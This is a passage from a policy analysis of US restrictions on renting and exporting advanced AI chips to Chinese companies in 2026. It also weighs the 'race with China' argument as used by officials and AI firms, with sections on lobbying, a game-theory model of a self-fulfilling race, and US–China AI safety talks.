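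Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS could therefore decide differently on applications to serve MiniMax and Huawei, even though the same licence requirement covers both.

The rule exempts chips used exclusively in "commercial recommender systems", which choose products, videos or other content for users. ByteDance could rent a large cluster to select videos, provided BIS receives a report, but would need a licence to train its Doubao chatbot on it. Chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS has to trust a statement about how a Chinese company uses them. The exemption therefore fits poorly with Kot's theory, because officials who had given up on telling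 uses apart would not have included it.

Headquarters also matter for other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States and BIS receives monthly reports. Even chip designers based in a friendly country such as Israel cannot qualify for "authorized" status under the new manufacturing rules, and they may need individual approval.

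BIS maintains that its 2023 wording, "for an entity", already covered rented chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, which is hard to reconcile with that position. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power. Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that "China has been exploiting for years", though some of that exploitation was companies renting chips in a way that BIS had told the industry was legal.

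### Lists still differ by company

The November rule covers all twelve developers in this reference's opening table, but the lists don't cover all of them. The table below updates Kot's spring 2025 compilation with later changes. Its information on chip approvals comes from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and, for ByteDance, from The Decoder.

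| Developer | Entity List | Pentagon's 1260H list | H200 or MI325X chips approved by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Yes, national security | Yes | None reported |
| SenseTime | Yes, human rights | Yes | None reported |
| iFlytek | Yes, human rights | None known | None reported |
| Z.ai | Yes, military modernisation | None known | None reported |
| Tencent | None known | Yes, since 2025 | 150,000 |
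| Alibaba | Singapore subsidiary only | Yes, since June 2026 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | None known | Yes, since June 2026 | 43,000 |
| ByteDance | None known | None known | Up to 75,000 |
| DeepSeek | Approved by committee, then held back | None known | None reported |
| Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun | None known | None known | None reported |

Huawei and SenseTime are also on the Treasury's list, which restricts investment. Whether a company is listed does not consistently match the strength of the public evidence about it or the size of its alleged offence. Moonshot, which the White House accused by name of copying an American model, is on none of the lists. BIS listed SenseTime and iFlytek over surveillance in Xinjiang, which has little to do with the usual arguments about advanced AI.

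A company named on a list can at least dispute what officials say about it. The Pentagon designated the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company in January 2021 under a 1999 law, citing its investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. In March a federal judge blocked the designation because the evidence was too weak, and in May the Pentagon agreed to drop it.

Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, sued after the Pentagon put it on the 1260H list in January 2024, but had less success. That October, the Pentagon removed Hesai and immediately relisted it, giving new reasons. A judge upheld the second listing in July 2025. Kot writes that the Pentagon removed both Xiaomi and Hesai without a court ruling, and reports speculation that it wanted to avoid revealing secret evidence. Kot's account omits the injunction in Xiaomi's case and the relisting of Hesai.

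The law had also changed between the two cases. The newer 1260H list covers contributors to military-civil fusion, which gives the Pentagon more grounds for listing a company than it had against Xiaomi. In December 2025, members of Congress asked the Pentagon to add Xiaomi and DeepSeek to the list, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms* (2026). Alibaba threatened to sue when it appeared on the list in February.

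Challenging BIS decisions is harder because the 2018 law that authorizes its controls exempts most of them from ordinary judicial review. A test based on where a company is headquartered also gives the company very little to challenge, since the company's conduct is irrelevant.

### What else could explain the change

Officials who describe Chinese companies as one actor will naturally prefer a rule that treats them as one. But this cannot explain when the rules changed, because Washington's description of China hardly changed between April 2025 and November 2026, while its chip policy tightened, loosened twice and tightened again. China's political system also changed little in that time, so the difficulty of distinguishing between Chinese companies cannot explain the timing either.

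Chips are easy to divert, which explains some of the November rule well. The United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of sending Nvidia chips to China in violation of US controls. Because a smuggler needs only a buyer with a plausible address, there is good reason to require licences for exports to Singapore and Malaysia, regardless of one's view of Chinese companies. The risk of diversion doesn't explain the restrictions on rentals well, because a rented chip stays in its data centre.

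Officials also worry about restricted firms that come back under new names. Nvidia applied to sell the H200 to buyers including Maginfra and New Matrix, which the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called fakes. According to Freedom Bunker, *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at the two companies' addresses and ownership ties to sanctioned firms. This supports Kot's account of why officials lose patience with lists. A headquarters test covers a new shell company in Shenzhen, but a shell company in Dubai can still hide its Chinese parent, so BIS also demands ownership checks. The suspended rule on companies at least half owned by listed parties would address the same problem without restricting every Chinese company.

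Trade bargaining explains many of the delays. Kot thinks pressure over a trade deal influenced the Huawei listing in 2019. The Pentagon withdrew its February 2026 list after a call from a senior White House official, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November Trump suggested Lutnick may have put off restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Bargaining does not easily explain the November rule itself, which came out the day Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi.

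Companies also lobbied, and their objections helped to defeat the diffusion rule. According to Freedom Bunker, Nvidia's general counsel met Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then told the officials drafting the H200 terms, "He wants this to go fast". Huang resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and BIS released its rule four days later. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the controversy had driven the decision.

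A 132-page rule could not have been written in four days, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access in January, so the scandal probably weakened opponents of a measure that already had support. Doshi may still be right about the date. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, which suggests that Commerce was reluctant. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that Huang has since returned as chief executive after Trump lobbied for it, so Nvidia may regain its influence.

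Kot's theory is most useful for explaining why officials, once they decided to act, chose a company's parent as the test, but it may now explain even that choice less well. BIS justified the 2022 controls mainly by what the Chinese military could do with chips. In the 2026 rule, it wrote that the restrictions would "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If the aim is to slow Chinese AI development in general, officials don't need to distinguish civilian companies from military ones.

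### Whether the controls slowed the companies

The November rule changed some companies' plans almost at once. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia from 2027 and suspended talks on other deals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned investors that the restrictions would set back companies across China and could slow their next models in the short term. Lau had little reason to exaggerate bad news to shareholders, though he may also have hoped that US officials would hear the warning.

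The rule could have a large effect because Chinese companies were expected to rent a lot of computing power abroad. But they will lose less of it if BIS grants many licences, if they use the exemption for recommender systems, or if enforcement is weak. It is too early to find a Chinese model that came out late or performed badly because of the rule.

The effect of the earlier controls is less certain. Z.ai reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and Chinese executives have complained of shortages for years. Yet the leading Chinese models have mostly stayed within a year of the leading American ones since 2023. This may be partly because the 2023 rule moved much of the computing abroad instead of stopping it, as the growth of data centres in Southeast Asia suggests.

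DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence that controls encouraged efficiency. It trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 rule. The H800's connections to other chips run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek's engineers said they worked around the slower connections by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and by designing the model so that each piece of text needed data from no more than four machines.

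Some of this work addressed a problem that American export rules had created. The controls did not necessarily help DeepSeek overall, because its engineers spent time working around a limitation that their American rivals did not have. With better chips, they could have used many of the same savings to train a larger model. Cheaper training also appeals to companies that can buy any chip.

The link between chip controls and open-weight models is weaker. A company that is short of chips has a reason to publish its weights, since customers can then run the model on their own hardware. DeepSeek had such a shortage in February 2025, when it temporarily stopped selling credit for its hosted models because it lacked server capacity. But ByteDance and Alibaba both face the same headquarters test, and ByteDance keeps its best models mostly closed while Alibaba publishes most of its own. Their different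 business models are a more likely explanation than export controls.

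## The argument that the United States is in a race with China

American officials have cited a race with China both when they restricted chip sales and when they allowed them. Companies cite it too, often against laws that would bind them. The argument against such a law, here called policy P, usually has this form:

1. The United States faces one Chinese contender.
2. That contender is trying to build decisive AI, meaning AI powerful enough to settle the rivalry.
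3. Whoever builds it first gains lasting dominance.
4. Policy P would slow the United States.
5. So the United States should reject policy P.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these four premises alone. P would also have to slow American developers enough for China to overtake them, and do too little good to justify that risk. If the best American models are six or seven months ahead, a testing law that delays each release by two weeks shortens the lead by two weeks, while a law that halved the pace of American research could eventually eliminate it. An opponent of such a law therefore needs to estimate how much it would slow American developers.

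Supporters of chip controls use the first three premises differently. They argue that the United States should adopt a policy because it slows China.

### Which premises need a single Chinese actor

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the premise about lasting dominance. At some point, AI systems would take over most of the work of improving AI. The leader's systems would be better at this work, so its lead would grow faster and faster. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons, such as missile defences that stop a rival's nuclear strike or cyberattacks that disable its nuclear forces. It could then neutralise its rivals with little loss to itself, or threaten to.

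People who expect humans to lose control of such systems reject this premise because they think nobody would win the race. People who expect AI to replace a lot of human work without overturning the balance of power also reject it, because they think a country could come second and still do well.

| Premise | If China's developers act as one | If they are separate companies |
|---|---|---|
| There is one Chinese contender | True | False; there are several, and they also compete with one another |
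| It seeks decisive AI | One aim to establish | Each company's aim needs its own evidence |
| The first to build it gains lasting dominance | China gains it | China gains it only if the state controls the company or its model |
| Policy P slows the United States | No difference | No difference |

A weaker version of the argument could hold even if the developers are separate. It requires only that one Chinese company could build decisive AI and that the state could take it over. DeepSeek's founder says AGI is his main goal, and the Chinese state has great power over companies, so this version deserves to be taken seriously.

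But the weaker version also implies a slower rival, because companies that keep their chips and discoveries to themselves will usually make less progress than a single project that pools them. An analyst who estimates how soon China could build AGI by adding up all the chips in the country is assuming a pooled project that the government has not created.

People who make this argument also treat American developers as a single actor. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Those left behind would include other American companies. The prediction had not come true by late 2026, when several companies in both countries were still within months of the leaders.

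### What the companies and their allies want

The table separates each speaker's argument from the speaker's interest, drawing mainly on Transformer's history of the race story.

| Speaker | Policy wanted | Argument | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers would escape both restrictions | Would have to obey the laws; faces copyright suits |
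| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Defeat of California's SB 1047 | The bill would let China take the lead | Invests in AI companies |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Democracies could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one | Controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Chip sales to China | America wins by sharing its technology | Sells the chips |
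| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | Chip sales to China | Chinese AI should depend on American chips | Has invested in AI companies, including xAI |
| Leading the Future, a political fundraising group | Federal AI rules in place of state ones | The wrong policies would let China pull ahead | Launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz |

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan (OpenAI 2025). The publication Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China and notes that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal. Many of the mentions refer to "the CCP" or "the PRC". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, contrasted American-led AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", a phrase that describes the Party as the developer.

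OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and in the next sentence called the company "state-controlled". The power to compel DeepSeek does not establish that the state controls it. OpenAI also attributed DeepSeek's greater willingness to explain crimes such as identity fraud to the Party's attitude to American intellectual property, but weak safety training is a much simpler explanation.

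OpenAI objected that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The enforcement point is partly right, since California cannot easily punish a company in Hangzhou for publishing weights. But a federal law would have the same problem, and a state could still regulate the American companies that host Chinese models. OpenAI's better objection is that dozens of states might set conflicting rules, which would be a problem even without Chinese competition.

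OpenAI argued that Chinese developers probably already have the same copyrighted data and will ignore other countries' restrictions on using it. This argument does not depend on Chinese developers acting as one, because DeepSeek and Moonshot could each train on the same books. It shows that a ban on training on copyrighted work would put American developers at a disadvantage, but it is weaker against a requirement to pay authors, which would raise OpenAI's costs without taking away its data.

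OpenAI cited competition with China years before it released ChatGPT. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman said at a 2017 meeting with US intelligence officials that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

### SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website funded by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

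To support that warning, the campaign needed to show that testing would cause a long delay. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would not have had to test anything. The bill could still have affected them indirectly if it discouraged large companies from publishing weights that start-ups build on. That concern is reasonable, but the harm would be much smaller than China taking the lead.

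Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out large models rather than risky uses, so the veto is weak evidence that the argument about China persuaded him.

### Two meanings of winning

Amodei and Sacks both say that the United States must win, but they disagree about what winning means. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. He has proposed a coalition of democracies that would develop AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would then press authoritarian countries to become democracies by offering them a share of the economic benefits and threatening them with its superior military.

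Amodei's case for chip controls depends on the premise about lasting dominance and on the Chinese state being able to use whatever a Chinese company builds. It does not depend on whether China's developers are one actor, since every one of them needs chips. Amodei doesn't apply the race argument to every safety law. In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, although the bill would have bound Anthropic too.

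Sacks believes the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, software and models. His former White House colleague Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If they are right, the race has no finish line at which one country gains lasting dominance, and each American chip sold to China is a small gain for the United States.

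Each position is reasonable on its own premises, although Beijing's reported resistance to purchases of the H200 is a practical problem for Sacks's.

### Advertising and public opinion

Leading the Future has raised more than $100 million, partly to influence the 2026 midterm elections. Its offshoot, Build American AI, planned to spend millions of dollars on issue adverts promoting federal regulation in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

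In May 2026 Wired reported that the offshoot's campaign also involved paid social media influencers, findings summarised in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. At first, influencers praised American AI in ordinary posts about family routines or productivity. They labelled some posts as adverts but did not always make clear who had paid. Later, marketing agencies asked for direct warnings that Chinese AI threatened Americans' jobs, data privacy and national security, sometimes offering thousands of dollars per video. Suggested scripts had creators mention the need to stay ahead of China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China.

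A privacy warning would be fair about DeepSeek's app but misleading about a Chinese model running on an American company's servers. Viewers who don't know who paid for a video also have less reason to wonder which kind of warning they are hearing.

It is unclear how much such messages change people's minds. In a 2018 survey experiment, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed Americans different short messages about an AI arms race with China. One message urged the United States to stay ahead, while another warned that a race could lead to war. The messages had little effect on support for military investment or for cooperation with China. Months of advertising might have a larger effect than one short message, and the survey predates ChatGPT by four years.

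### What critics say about the industry's role

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that since the mid-2010s the idea of a US–China arms race has been used mainly to resist regulation, mostly by people with industry motives. In an early example, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

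Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors give a longer history in a 2026 paper, arguing that technology companies have used the race to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One co-author wrote Transformer's article and another edits the site, so the article is not independent support for the paper. The site's main funder also has close links with Anthropic, although the article criticises Amodei along with the others.

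The paper's examples include the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI, which both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. The companies clearly gained from higher spending, but the Pentagon might have bought the same systems without their urging.

In January 2025 Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, placed a full-page newspaper advert telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". By November 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer and had published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

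Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' history is good evidence that companies promote the race story when it suits them, but weaker evidence that they created the policy. Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies on chip exports, so "industry influence" cannot explain which of them gets its way. The race argument also sometimes fails. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

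### Whether deregulation would help even in a race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing for security, and asks whether removing safety rules would help. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would help, and says this belief rests on three assumptions.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentage gaps are hard to interpret, as the estimates of the Chinese lag show, and a country that always stays seven months ahead still has a lead. But Abiri is right that a rival gets whatever the leader has within a few months. A lead that short could be decisive only if AI had begun to improve itself very quickly.

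The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty for investors. But much of the research behind this point concerns environmental regulation, and how factories respond to pollution limits may not predict how AI developers respond to safety tests.

The third is that speed improves security overall. Abiri expects deregulation to leave the United States more exposed to disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to uncontrollable AI. This is Abiri's strongest argument, because an American model that helps someone design a pathogen endangers Americans however far behind China is. The argument supports rules aimed at those dangers but does not show that every proposed AI law would reduce them.

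### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Critics fear that talk of a race with China will be self-fulfilling, leading people who wrongly believe there is a race to act in ways that start one.

Suppose each country can either race, cutting back on safety checks, or develop AI carefully. The payoffs in the table are invented, and the American payoff is listed first.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
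| **The United States is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 4 from being careful and 3 from racing, so it does better by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 0 from being careful and 1 from racing, so it does better by racing. China faces the same payoffs, so each country prefers to race only if it expects the other to race.

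Let p be the probability American officials assign to China racing. On average, being careful is worth 4(1 − p) and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, which equals 3 − 2p. Racing is therefore better when p is above one half.

Now suppose neither government plans to race, but American officials keep announcing that a race is under way. Chinese officials raise their estimate of the probability that the United States will race from 30 to 60 per cent, and decide to race themselves. American officials see this and conclude that they were right. Both countries then race, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4.

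This argument holds only for certain payoffs. If racing against a careful rival brought lasting dominance, its payoff might be 5 rather than 3. Each country would then do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do, and calmer language would not help. Critics of race rhetoric therefore have to reject the premise that racing would bring lasting dominance, or at least think that dominance is unlikely or not worth the danger.

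Rendall and colleagues suggest another change to the table, arguing that a country that races risks losing control of its own AI as well as being overtaken or provoking a war. If the risk of losing control were great enough, the payoff when both countries race would fall below 0, and a country might do better by staying careful even if its rival races. But the rival could also lose control of its AI while racing alone, with terrible results for both countries, so the payoff of 0 for staying careful while the rival races would have to fall too.

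They also point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so neither government can easily estimate p. A government may then rely more on what the other side says. The table simplifies this problem by showing China as one player. If DeepSeek and Alibaba choose for themselves, American officials have to estimate what each company will do and whether the Chinese government would stop it or help it.

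There is some evidence that American rhetoric affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House released the AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about racing for global dominance made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly including the Taiwan Strait.

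The participant's remark is one anecdote about an argument, and Rhodium is partly forecasting, so neither shows that Beijing has begun to race towards AGI. If the prophecy is coming true, the main results so far are retaliation and a stronger push for Chinese chips.

### Replies from people who take the race seriously

Defenders of the race argument can use the same payoffs with one change. If being careful while China races would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, then being careful has an expected value of 4(1 − p) − 4p, or 4 − 8p, and racing is better whenever p is above one sixth. An official could therefore think that China is probably not racing and still decide that the risk of being wrong is too high.

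This is the best reply to critics who say only that China does not seem to be racing. But it depends on how bad coming second would be, and it does not account for the harm of racing by mistake, which Rendall and colleagues consider enormous. Some policies are useful whether or not China is racing. For example, the United States could protect its model weights from theft without dropping any safety tests.

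Another reply is that the military stakes are real. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. This is a good reason for the United States to prepare for faster warfare, but that preparation doesn't require AGI or lasting dominance, and it has little to do with whether California should make developers test chatbots.

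Defenders can also point out that the competition did not begin with American lobbying. Transformer itself says American fears of losing a race began with China's 2017 AI plan, while AI Now dates the start of the industry's rhetoric a little earlier. On either account, American companies did not invent China's ambition to lead. Critics can accept this and still deny that China is trying to build decisive AI.

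Some defenders argue that chip controls are already working. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund and former congressman Will Hurd took this side in a debate at Johns Hopkins University, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that Chinese companies use twice the computing power to get the same results. If so, the controls give the United States an advantage, but its importance depends on whether anyone can gain lasting dominance.

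### How China answers

Chinese officials and state media respond to the threat narrative by saying that China wants cooperation and is no threat. They also say that the United States is afraid because China is winning, which fits awkwardly with the first message.

In July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted a summit on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. This account treats Washington as a single actor with a single motive, as many American accounts treat China. It also accepts that there is a race, which helps Americans who argue that there is one. China Daily did the same in October when it claimed that the gap with American models was at a record low.

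Chinese leaders stress safety in diplomacy. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. China also has an interest in international limits on the most advanced AI, because they would probably slow the leading country most.

Americans who call for such limits are sometimes accused of helping Beijing. When Senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists in calling for international cooperation on AI in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres, and that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it". China may well be running such a campaign, but many Americans have their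 own reasons to want AI rules.

### Talks on AI safety

That spring, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Yet he later led the American side in AI talks with China.

China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). It was to be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials met shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

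At the Washington summit, the countries agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for handling serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had not said which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. According to the White House, the two governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The term makes ordinary software sound like the decisive AI in the race argument. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough but analysts valued the working groups it created.

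In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If each side could check the other's tests, such exchanges would do more than the incident channel to prevent a self-fulfilling race, because they would help each side see whether the other was being careful.

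Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released its rule on rented chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi said something broader, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but neither government can easily hold the other to the promise without a shared text.

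These talks took place despite the race framing. Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the race. He told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories should keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Rivals often set up emergency channels to avoid an accidental disaster, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

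The race argument may still have limited what the talks could achieve, since neither government has agreed to restrict its most advanced models. But Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That objection would rule out international limits even if China were not a competitor, so it is hard to know how much the race argument contributed.

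Chip controls are a more immediate threat to the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, even as China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce they extended in September expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
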